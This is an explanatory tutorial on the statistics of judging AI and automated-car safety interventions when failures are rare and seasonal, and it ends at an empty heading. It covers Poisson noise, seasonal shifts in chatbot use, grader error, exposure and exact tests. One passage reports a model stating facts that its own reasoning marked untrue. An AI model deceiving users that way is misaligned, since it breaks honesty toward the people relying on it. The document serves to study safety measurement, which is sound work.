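# Evaluating safety interventions when failures are rare and seasonal

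## Why rare and seasonal failures are hard to evaluate

A safety intervention is a change meant to make a system fail less often, such as a software update for driverless taxis or a filter on a chatbot's replies. The usual way to find out whether it worked is to count failures before and after the change. This works well when failures are common and conditions are steady. But some serious failures happen only a few times in 100,000 uses, and their frequency can vary with the time of year. A drop after the intervention may then be due to chance or the season, and a real improvement may not show up in the counts.

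### Rates, ratios and counterfactuals

The *intervention* is the safety measure an analyst is evaluating. *Exposure* is the number of opportunities for failure, such as conversations, miles driven or encounters with a stopped school bus. The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by exposure. An assistant that gives 12 harmful replies in 600,000 conversations has a failure rate of 2 per 100,000 conversations.

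Raw failure counts mislead unless they are divided by exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the crash reports that US regulators collect from operators of automated cars. The reports do not adjust for exposure, so a fleet that drives more miles, or drives in harder conditions, will tend to report more crashes even if its software is no worse. Adjusting for mileage alone is not enough, because the roads and operating conditions also have to be comparable.

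The *rate ratio* expresses the effect of an intervention:

rate ratio = failure rate after the intervention ÷ failure rate without it

A ratio of 0.5 means that the intervention halved the failure rate, and a ratio of 1 means that it had no effect. The denominator is the *counterfactual* rate, which is what the failure rate would have been in the same period without the intervention. Nobody can observe this rate, because the intervention did take place, so an analyst has to estimate it. The simplest estimate is the rate in the preceding period, which is right only if everything else stayed the same.

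### Chance variation in small counts

Even when nothing about a system or its users changes, the number of failures differs from month to month. The Poisson distribution describes this variation. It applies when there are many opportunities for failure, each with the same small probability, and when one failure does not make another more likely. If μ is the expected number of failures in a period, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

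P(k) = μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!

The variance of this distribution equals its mean, so its standard deviation is √μ. With 10 expected failures, the standard deviation is 3.2, about a third of the count. Five or fewer failures occur in roughly 7% of such periods, and fifteen or more in roughly 8%. A fall of at least six from one month to the next, say from 13 to 7, happens by chance about one time in ten. With 1,000 expected failures, the standard deviation is 32, or 3% of the count. Relative noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the expected count, so halving it takes four times as many failures.

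Some language model failures are so rare that even a large sample contains few of them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates for four successive OpenAI models, measured by running an automatic grader, a program that labels each reply as a failure or not, on ChatGPT conversations. Depending on the model, unsafe help with self-harm occurred between 3.7 and 5.6 times per 100,000 replies, and support for extremist causes between 0.1 and 4.6 times. At 3.7 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 26 cases, give or take 5 from chance alone. Other failures are far more common. GPT-5.4, the latest of the four models, presented facts that its own reasoning marked as untrue about 322 times per 100,000 replies. The same sample would contain over 2,000 of those, so chance would have little effect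 on the measured rate.

When failures are very rare, the count is usually zero. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. Under a Poisson model, the expected count is 0.1 and the probability of seeing no failures is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. An operator who sees none has therefore learned little about whether the failure can happen.

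All of this assumes that failures occur independently, which is the best case. If one user finds a trick and repeats it fifty times, or a trick spreads online, failures arrive in clusters and the counts vary by more than √μ, which statisticians call *overdispersion*.

### Three sources of seasonality

Failures can be seasonal because people use the system more at some times of year, because the users and their purposes change, or because the world around the system changes.

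School terms strongly affect how much people use AI assistants. According to OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026), Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, and more than 180 million in summer. In July 2023, the AI researcher François Chollet told Fortune (2023) that ChatGPT was no longer booming and attributed the decline to summer vacation. Use also varies within a term. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes a university course assistant whose traffic rose as midterm and final exams approached and fell during the autumn break.

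If only the number of conversations changes, dividing failures by conversations corrects for the change. Half as many conversations produce half as many failures, so the failure rate stays the same.

A change in the mix of users and requests is harder to deal with, because it changes the failure rate itself. In its *Economic Index* report of March 2026, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, compared a week of conversations in February with a sample from the previous November. Coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations on its consumer site, and personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. Winter holidays explained some of this. In a footnote, Massenkoff, Lyubich and colleagues (2026) reported that coursework fell by 5 percentage points in countries where school was in session and by 12 points where most students were on break. If the two groups of countries were otherwise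 alike, the holidays account for about 7 of the 12 points. A likely cause of the other 5 is the many first-time users whom the company's Super Bowl advertisements had just brought in.

The mix of conversations also changes over much shorter periods. Anthropic (2026) reported in the June edition of the index that personal conversations make up about 35% of use on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support and medical advice. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If a model fails 5 times per 100,000 personal conversations and once per 100,000 others, its overall failure rate is 2.4 per 100,000 on weekdays and about 3.0 at weekends, a rise of a quarter with no change in the model. An operator who compared a working week with a holiday week could mistake such a rise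 for a safety problem.

The mix of users changes with the seasons, as do the topics. Similarweb, a web analytics company, found in 2023 that the share of ChatGPT users aged 18 to 24 dropped over the summer, especially in the United States. A failure that mainly affects young adults would become rarer in July for that reason alone.

Changes in the environment matter most for systems that act in the physical world. A robotaxi can pass a stopped school bus only on days when school buses run, and it drives in more rain and darkness in some months than in others. Such changes also affect chatbots. Williams and colleagues list world events, new third-party tools and seasonal patterns of use among the reasons that one period's conversations are a poor guide to the next.

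### How good the usage data are

There is strong evidence that chatbot use is seasonal, but too few figures have been published to calculate a seasonal correction. OpenAI gives figures only for a school-year peak and a summer low, not for the months in between. Microsoft's *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with its Copilot assistant by hour and by month. Education topics dipped over the summer and relationship topics rose around Valentine's Day, according to the summary in TechRadar's *AI chatbots are now integrated 'into the full texture of human life'*. But the data cover only January to September 2025, so no calendar month occurs twice.

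TechRadar reported that OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many different models, recorded 78.3 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on 18 September 2025, against a daily average of 36.7 billion in June. This compares a single record day with a monthly average, and as Futurism pointed out, OpenRouter's data does not cover every ChatGPT user.

Without at least two full years of data, the effects of season and growth are hard to tell apart. Copilot's users asked more about society, culture and history in September than in January. This difference could be a yearly pattern or a lasting shift. For Bing Copilot, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced such trends to differences between people who had started using it at different dates, and found that individual users had not changed their habits in the same way. Trends with this cause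 do not reverse when the season changes.

None of these sources reports failures by season, so the evidence that failure rates are seasonal is indirect. The weekly rates in Williams and colleagues are the closest to direct evidence. For the median category of failure, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed between successive models. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI was also updating its system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives, during the same weeks. Some of the weekly variation must also be chance, because weekly counts of rare failures are very small.

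### A hypothetical assistant

A made-up case with known numbers will serve as the running example. The operator of an AI assistant checks 500,000 randomly chosen conversations every month, and for now the check makes no mistakes. Averaged over the year, 2 conversations per 100,000 contain a failure, hence 10 a month. The expected count in month m, with January as month 1, is

10 × (1 + 0.5 cos(2π(m − 1)/12))

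It peaks at 15 in January and falls to 5 in July.

| Month | Expected failures | Rate per 100,000 | Standard deviation of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| February, December | 14.3 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| March, November | 12.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| April, October | 10.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| May, September | 7.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| June, August | 5.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| July | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

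The operator checks the same number of conversations each month, so changes in the volume of use cannot produce this pattern. The mix of requests or the environment must be changing. The curve's smoothness and size are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple. A real assistant's failures would more likely peak several times a year, around exams, holidays and tax deadlines, on top of a trend from new users.

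### Why the two problems compound

When failures are rare, evaluating an intervention takes a long time. An operator that averages 10 failures a month needs ten months to record about 100, the number required to reduce chance variation to 10% of the count. Reducing it to 5% takes 400 failures, or more than three years. For severe crashes of automated cars, Lin and colleagues estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to demonstrate a difference in safety.

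An observation period as long as ten months covers most of the seasonal cycle, so the expected number of failures will rarely be the same before and after the intervention. The operator could instead compare only June with July, when the expected count barely changes, but would then have to judge the intervention on five or six failures in each month.

A long sampling period can also span several model versions. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5 from August to early November 2025, GPT-5.1 from then until early December, GPT-5.2 from December to the end of January, and GPT-5.4 during two weeks of March 2026. Each model was sampled in a different part of the school year, so a difference between their failure rates could be due to the model or the time of year. Anthropic's one-week sample from February has a similar problem, because that week coincided with the release of a new model, Claude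 Opus 4.6, and with the advertising campaign, while students in some countries were on holiday.

Checking more conversations reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of the season. If the operator checked 5 million a month, the expected counts would be 150 in January and 50 in July, a gap too large for chance to explain. A useless filter installed in spring would then appear to have worked, and the drop would be highly statistically significant.

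### What the main designs compare

Designs for such data differ mainly in which data they use to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the intervention. A *pre-post comparison* uses one period just before the intervention. Seasonal adjustment corrects that estimate for the time of year, for instance by using the same months of an earlier year.

An *interrupted time series* compares outcomes after an intervention with a projection of the earlier pattern, using many time points on both sides. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* (Taljaard, McKenzie and colleagues, 2014) applies this design to a programme meant to improve emergency care at 11 English ambulance services. The odds that a stroke patient received all the recommended treatments rose fourfold over the programme's 86 weeks. But the odds were already rising before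 the programme began, and that trend alone would have multiplied them by 2.9. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

A *comparison group* shows what happened over the same dates where the intervention did not reach, such as in another city or among users who still have the old version. The contrast in Anthropic's data between countries in term and countries on holiday works the same way, with the holiday in place of the intervention. With language models, unlike road traffic, an operator can also have both the old and the new model write the next reply in past conversations, so that the two face exactly the same requests from the same season.

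## Counting failures and opportunities for failure

All of these designs compare failure rates. A harmful reply must pass through several steps to be counted in a dataset, and a change in any of those steps can look like an effect of the intervention.

### From event to data point

Suppose the assistant in the running example gives a user dangerous advice about self-harm. Someone first has to notice, perhaps because the operator happens to draw the conversation for its monthly check or because the user's family complains. A grader then compares the reply with a written definition of failure and labels it. An analyst adds up the month's failures and divides the total by the exposure.

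The recorded rate can fall at each step while the assistant stays just as dangerous. If the operator moves the complaint button into a submenu, fewer complaints arrive. If it narrows the definition of failure to explicit instructions, vaguer advice no longer counts. If it builds the assistant into a spreadsheet program and harmless questions about formulas double the number of conversations, the failure rate per conversation halves, although just as many people receive dangerous advice. Changes in counting can also hide a real improvement, for instance when a company introduces a filter and starts searching harder for failures in the same month.

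California has expanded what companies testing automated cars must report, so Lin and colleagues warn that comparisons between figures reported under the old and new rules must allow for the difference. OpenAI cautions in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its measurement tools change, and that future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones.

### Grader error when failures are rare

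So far we have assumed that the operator's monthly check makes no mistakes. A real grader misses some failures and flags some harmless conversations. Its *sensitivity* is the share of failures it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations it flags.

Let p be the true failure rate and N the number of conversations. Then pN conversations contain a failure, and the grader flags sensitivity × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it flags false-positive rate × (1 − p)N of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

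observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same equation for language models that grade answers, with correct answers in place of failures.

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 10 per 100,000 classifies 99.99% of harmless conversations correctly. If the true failure rate is 2 per 100,000, the grader flags on average 1.8 real failures and 10 harmless conversations in every 100,000 conversations, so the observed rate is 11.8 per 100,000. If an intervention halves the true rate, the grader flags 0.9 real failures and still flags 10 harmless conversations. The observed rate falls by only 8%, to 10.9 per 100,000, and the apparent rate ratio is 0.92 instead of 0.5.

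| What changes | True rate | Sensitivity | False positives | Observed rate | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.9 | 10 | 11.8 | |
| True rate halves | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | −8% |
| Grader raises fewer false alarms | 2 | 0.9 | 5 | 6.8 | −42% |
| Grader misses more failures | 2 | 0.6 | 10 | 11.2 | −5% |
| True rate halves, grader raises more false alarms | 1 | 0.9 | 11 | 11.9 | +1% |

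(Rates are per 100,000 conversations.)

Improving the grader's accuracy on harmless conversations from 99.99% to 99.995% lowers the observed failure rate five times as much as halving the number of real failures does. Missed failures distort the comparison between periods less than false positives do. If the grader catches 90% of failures in both periods, this multiplies both rates by 0.9, so the rate ratio stays the same, though there are fewer failures to count. False positives add the same amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1 even if the grader is the same in both periods.

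With 500,000 conversations a month, the operator would see about 59 flags before the intervention and 54 or 55 after it. The standard deviation of the monthly count is nearly 8, so a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 100 healthy people for each sick one. OpenAI accepts some false positives because a system that flagged fewer conversations would miss too many of the unsafe ones.

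### Correcting the count

An analyst who knows the grader's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. It turns 11.8 back into 2, but it needs a very exact false-positive rate. If the true false-positive rate is 10 per 100,000 and the analyst assumes 9, the corrected failure rate is 3.1. If the analyst assumes 11, it is 0.9. Assuming 12 gives a negative result, a limitation that *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes. Negative results can be set to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in estimating how often pairs drawn from different reviews were similar. Its grader was wrong about 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so every observed rate below 3.2% becomes zero. With a grader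 like that, a failure that occurs twice in 100,000 conversations would be undetectable.

Lee and colleagues show how to include uncertainty about the grader in a confidence interval. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labelled cases are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That is useful for a benchmark where models get half the answers right, but too imprecise for rare failures, because 10 percentage points is 10,000 per 100,000. To estimate a false-positive rate of 10 per 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate, people would have to check about a million harmless conversations.

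Having people review the flagged cases takes much less work, since the operator has only 59 a month. Before the intervention, reviewers who make no mistakes reject the 50 false alarms and confirm 9 failures. Afterward they confirm 4 or 5, so the rate ratio is 0.5 again. Reviewers should not know which period a conversation comes from, because someone who expects the filter to work may judge later cases more leniently.

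Human reviewers also make mistakes. OpenAI reports that the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. If reviewers wrongly confirm one in ten of the 50 false alarms, they add 5 cases to each month's count. The average count then falls from 14 to 9.5, a ratio of 0.68. This understates the improvement but is far closer to the truth than 0.92.

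Reviewing flagged cases cannot reveal what the grader misses. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic check flagged none, while human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Part of the cause was a design error in the check that blocked releases, which reacted only to crashes, missing replies and violations of fixed rules. It ignored the suspected bugs that the grader, a language model, had noted in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. The grader was also worse at catching defects that depend on several turns, such as a wrong item in the cart, than replies in the wrong language. The study covers one company's product, whose defects are common, so its numbers do not carry over to rare failures. The pattern of misses matters more, because an intervention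 that removes failures visible in a single reply but leaves those that build up over a long conversation would look more effective than it is.

To estimate how many failures the grader misses, an operator can also review a random sample of unflagged conversations, but when failures are rare, a small sample can reveal only a large number of misses. If reviewers find no failures in n conversations, the true rate among such conversations could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 conversations that is 300 per 100,000, while the example grader misses only 0.2 per 100,000. The operator can find more missed failures with the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among conversations that scored just below the grader's threshold. If it reviews one in five of these, each failure it finds counts as five in the estimate.

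The operator can also test the grader on known failures. If the grader flags 180 out of 200, its sensitivity is about 90%, give or take 4 percentage points. This works only if the known failures resemble the unknown ones. If the same grader helped find the known failures, the sensitivity estimate will be too high.

The operator should grade both periods with the same grader, instructions, threshold and definition of failure. If a better grader becomes available, the operator can use it to regrade stored conversations from before the intervention. Otherwise, the operator may mistake a change in the grader for a change in the assistant.

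Even a frozen grader can make different mistakes on different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by more than 14 points. This is an extreme case, because the grader was little better than chance at judging Gemma's biology answers. But a safety update can easily change the style of replies. If a new version adds a helpline number to everything it says about suicide, a grader may treat the number as a sign of safety and pass bad advice that it would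 have flagged before. Reviewers therefore need to label cases from both versions.

### Choosing the exposure

The failure rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose an assistant fails in 2 of every 100,000 replies and conversations average five replies. It then fails about 10 times per 100,000 conversations. If an update lengthens conversations to an average of six replies but leaves failures per reply unchanged, failures per conversation rise by 20%. Failures per reply describe the model's behaviour, while failures per conversation are closer to what a user experiences.

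Rates can differ widely depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The percentage for messages is lower even though its definition is broader and includes implicit signs.

It usually helps to count only situations in which the failure could occur. For dangerous advice about self-harm, these are conversations in which a user brings up self-harm. For passing a stopped school bus, they are encounters with stopped school buses rather than miles driven. Unrelated conversations, such as questions about spreadsheet formulas, then don't dilute the rate. If more users are in distress before exams, the denominator rises along with the number of failures, which removes part of the seasonal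 pattern from the rate. However, someone has to identify the relevant conversations, and a grader that does this makes its own errors. The intervention can also change the denominator. A model that asks users how they feel may prompt more of them to mention self-harm, which would lower the failure rate even if the intervention prevented no failures.

Tests on prepared prompts usually leave out exposure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how often users make such requests. In a benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of queries and sexual ones 5.93%. This gives about 1 unrefused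 self-harm request and about 900 unrefused sexual requests per 100,000 queries. The paper reports about 120 for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula. These figures are rough because users phrase requests differently from benchmark authors and a model can answer harmlessly without refusing.

### Separating harm from exposure

Researchers outside a company seldom have access to its logs. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they estimate harm and exposure separately for two successive periods. The analyst first writes down a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, the harmful event to count and the time period. Direct measurements are the best evidence, followed by combinations of indirect figures and then expert estimates. If the plausible range spans more than a factor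 of 100, the analyst should give no estimate.

The trends in exposure and harm per exposure then determine the risk's category. A risk is "escalating" if both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, and "receding" if both fall. It is "unclassifiable" if the data are insufficient to determine the direction of either trend.

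Their main case study concerns conversations in which US users seek support about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm or fails to discourage them. Since nobody publishes these numbers, Mengesha and colleagues built them up from other sources:

1. From ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot web traffic and the share of its users in the US, they estimated that weekly US chatbot users grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
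2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure from October 2025.
3. They assumed that 60% of these conversations got an undesired response until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (relevant conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harm (those with an undesired response) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
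| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Total harm is exposure multiplied by harm per exposure, so it grew by a factor of 3 × 0.56, or about 1.7. By these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation, but their use grew so fast that the number of harmful conversations still rose by about two thirds. This case falls in the "mitigating" category. An analyst would have concluded that chatbots had become more dangerous if they had only the harm totals, and might have missed that more people were being harmed if they had only the rate.

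The estimates are much less reliable than the arithmetic. Harm is calculated by multiplying exposure by an assumed share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by exposure mostly gives back the assumed share. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore depends almost entirely on the third step. Those shares come from OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations, and OpenAI states that error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary traffic, because it chose examples that were likely to produce bad responses. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably too high, at least for ChatGPT. The ratio could still be about right if real conversations improved as much as the tests did and other companies' chatbots improved at a similar rate.

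The second step assumes that the share of users in crisis is the same in every month and on every chatbot, so the estimate contains no seasonality. Yearly totals also hide when the change happened. The paper's inputs imply that undesired conversations rose from about 300,000 in January 2025 to about 600,000 in July, then fell to about 130,000 in December. The 2025 total is higher than the 2024 total, even though there were far fewer undesired conversations in December 2025 than in January. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a spike and reversal within a period as a steady change.

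They also express the uncertainty as probabilities: 59% for mitigating, 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating. These come from a simulation in which harm can be off by a factor of two and exposure by a factor of 1.5. The simulation draws the two errors independently, but in this case harm was calculated from exposure, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

For automated cars the failure count is better, but the exposure is still uncertain. US regulators received 537 crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They estimated the 2025 total by scaling up the mileage of Waymo, the largest US operator, using the average of two guesses at its share of all automated miles, 49% and 68%. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 per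 million miles if the share were 49%, and about 7.5 if it were 68%. The rate could therefore have fallen by anywhere from 20% to 53%, depending on the assumed share. The 68% is also Waymo's share of crash reports, which equals its share of miles only if its cars crash as often per mile as other operators' cars.

### Incident databases

Many counts of AI failures come from public databases of news reports. The number of entries is the product of three quantities:

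entries = exposure × failure rate × probability that a failure enters the database

If a system's use doubles, its failure rate per use halves, and each failure becomes 50% more likely to be recorded in the database, the number of entries rises by 50% even though the system has become twice as safe.

The last factor is itself a product of several probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six steps. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the database's maintainers have to pick up the report and decide that it fits their definition. If half of the cases that reach each step pass it, fewer than 2% enter the database. Raising the pass rate of one step from 50% to 75%, for instance because journalists become interested in chatbots, increases the number of entries by half. Sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers is the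 most likely to reach the database, and slow or diffuse harm is the least likely.

The two best-known databases collect reports differently. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, and 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 reports, so one contributor joining or leaving can shift the trend. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news articles. It processes them in four-day windows, so it can count a later article about the same event as a new incident.

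For the self-harm question, the AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Those entries described 2 cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries accounted for almost all of that increase, one about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm and one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A company can therefore make its record look worse by publishing more about a problem. In the OECD monitor, matches rose from 8 to 77, but removing duplicates and general articles left 1 individual case in 2024 and 3 in 2025.

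These databases are especially unreliable for judging an intervention. Companies often act after a scandal, when press attention peaks, so the number of entries may fall afterwards just because journalists move on. Reports also arrive late, sometimes by years, so the most recent months are incomplete and the period after the intervention looks safer than it was. The program Mengesha and colleagues use to search the databases can leave out the latest three months to reduce this problem.

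Changes in who reports can have the same effect in data from professional sources. In Verizon's annual breach reports, data breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations contribute data. Poisson variation alone would almost never produce so large a drop, so the change in contributors is the more likely cause. Most of the sector's breaches also had no firm size recorded, so some breaches at large firms may be missing from the large-firm count.

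Incident databases are more useful for showing that a kind of failure happens at all and for setting a minimum on its frequency. In the self-harm case, the minimum has little effect on the estimate, because even the highest count from the AI Incident Database is less than 3% of the 4 million harmful conversations estimated for 2025.

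## Comparing one period before with one period after

An analyst comparing the periods before and after an intervention first needs to know how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

### An exact test for two counts

Przyborowski and Wilenski published an exact test for comparing two Poisson counts in 1940. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, retell their example of a buyer of clover seed. A 100-gram sample taken from a sack before shipping contains no seeds of dodder, a weed. When the sack arrives, the buyer finds three dodder seeds in another 100 grams. If the contents of the sack have not changed, each of the three seeds was equally likely to turn up in either sample, so the probability of finding all three in the second is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. Finding all three in the first would have been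 just as surprising. Adding the two probabilities gives a *p-value* of 0.25, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so the buyer has little evidence that the contents changed.

The same reasoning works for any two counts. Let x₀ be the number of failures before the intervention, x₁ the number after it, and n their total. Let e₀ and e₁ be the exposure in the two periods. If the failure rate is the same in both, each failure falls in the later period with probability

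θ = e₁ / (e₀ + e₁)

Given the total, the later count then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ:

P(x₁ = k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) · θ^k · (1 − θ)^(n − k)

The true failure rate multiplies the expected count in both periods, so it cancels out of θ and the analyst never has to estimate it. To test for a fall, the analyst adds up the probabilities of x₁ or fewer later failures and doubles the sum, because a rise would have been surprising too.

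Suppose an operator records 30 failures in the three months before an update and 4 in the month after it, with the same number of conversations each month. Then θ is 1/4, and the p-value is 0.10. The monthly rate has fallen by 60%, from 10 failures to 4, but one month of data after the update is too little to rule out chance.

The exact test is too cautious when failures are few, because a small total allows only a few possible p-values. With equal exposure, even five failures before and none after give a p-value of 0.06, so a total of five can never be significant at the 5% level. In every case that Krishnamoorthy and Thomson calculated for equal rates, the test's false-alarm rate was below the intended 5%. Their alternative, the E-test, uses both counts to estimate a common failure rate. It then calculates how often two Poisson counts with that rate would differ by at least as much as the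 observed counts, relative to the standard error of the difference. For the weed seeds, it gives a p-value of 0.09 instead of 0.25. Its false-alarm rate sometimes slightly exceeds 5%. For large counts, the two tests nearly agree.

### A confidence interval for the rate ratio

A p-value does not show how large the effect might be. For that the analyst needs a confidence interval for the rate ratio, and the binomial distribution provides one. As Fay (2010), in *Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data*, explains, a rate ratio ρ changes the probability that a failure falls in the later period to e₁ρ / (e₀ + e₁ρ). Solving for ρ gives

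ρ = e₀θ / (e₁(1 − θ))

The analyst calculates an exact binomial interval for θ and converts both ends with this formula. If failures fall from 10 to 1 with equal exposure, the later period has 1 of the 11 failures. The 95% interval for θ is then 0.2% to 41%, which gives an interval of 0.002 to 0.70 for the rate ratio. The intervention may have prevented anywhere from about 30% of failures to nearly all of them.

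Many programs use a quicker method, the Wald interval, which treats the logarithm of the rate ratio as normally distributed:

log(ρ) ± 1.96 √(1/x₀ + 1/x₁)

For counts of 10 and 1, this formula gives an interval of 0.013 to 0.78, with a lower limit more than five times the exact one. The formula assumes the logarithm of the ratio varies symmetrically, but a count of 1 could easily have been 2, which doubles the ratio, or 0, which makes the ratio zero and its logarithm undefined.

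Larger counts do not always solve the problem. Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *Best estimator for bivariate Poisson regression*, calculated how often several kinds of interval miss the true ratio. Each end of a 95% interval should miss it 2.5% of the time. The rate for Wald intervals was far from 2.5% even with 20 or more expected failures in both groups, if one group had many more than the other. Such imbalance is common after a release, when an operator has a long record of the old version and a short one of the new. An interval based on the likelihood ratio, which compares how well different values of ρ explain the data, missed less than 1.5 times as often as intended when both expected counts were above 1. Gillibert and colleagues recommend it over the Wald interval, which was the default in SAS, SPSS and Stata when they wrote. Their calculations exclude cases where either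 count is zero.

Software can also print a p-value and an interval that contradict each other. Fay describes 2 serious reactions among 17,877 people who took an established treatment and a hypothetical 10 among 20,000 who took a new one. The standard function in the statistics program R returned a significant p-value of 0.042, but its interval for the rate ratio was 0.02 to 1.05, which includes 1. The function calculated the p-value by adding up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the observed one, but it used the doubling method for the interval, which would have given a p-value of 0.061. The two methods always agree when exposure is equal and the question is whether the rate changed. When exposure is unequal, an analyst should choose one method before seeing the data. Fay's software package *exactci* (2025) calculates matching p-values and intervals.

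### A useless filter in spring

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical assistant installs a filter on 1 April, and the filter has no effect. The operator compares the three months before with the three months after. The expected number of failures is about 42 (15.0 + 14.3 + 12.5) from January to March and about 23 (10.0 + 7.5 + 5.7) from April to June.

If the actual counts are 42 and 23, the failure rate has fallen by 45%. With n = 65 and θ = 1/2, the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.025, and the confidence interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.31 to 0.93. The operator would conclude that the filter works. The counts would vary around these values, but nearly 60% of such comparisons would show a significant fall.

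The test is a valid way to check whether the failure rate changed, and the rate did fall. The error is using the January-to-March rate as the counterfactual, since failures would have become rarer in spring even without the filter.

The size and direction of the error depend on the date. This table shows the expected counts around a useless intervention:

| Date of intervention | Three months before → after | Ratio | Six months before → after | Ratio |
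|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 36.8 → 41.8 | 1.14 | 55.0 → 65.0 | 1.18 |
| 1 April | 41.8 → 23.2 | 0.55 | 78.7 → 41.3 | 0.53 |
| 1 July | 23.2 → 18.2 | 0.78 | 65.0 → 55.0 | 0.85 |
| 1 October | 18.2 → 36.8 | 2.03 | 41.3 → 78.7 | 1.90 |

The season can also hide a real improvement. If the operator installed a filter on 1 October that halved failures, it would expect about 18 failures in both the three months before and the three months after. The filter would look useless, and the operator might remove it.

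Longer windows do not help unless they cover whole years. Six-month windows compare one half of the year with the other. For the April filter, they show a slightly larger spurious fall than three-month windows do. The higher counts also lower the p-value from 0.025 to below 0.001, so the operator becomes more confident in a false conclusion. Comparing full years, or the same months of two different years, would cancel out the seasonal pattern if it stayed the same from year to year.

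### Acting after a bad spell

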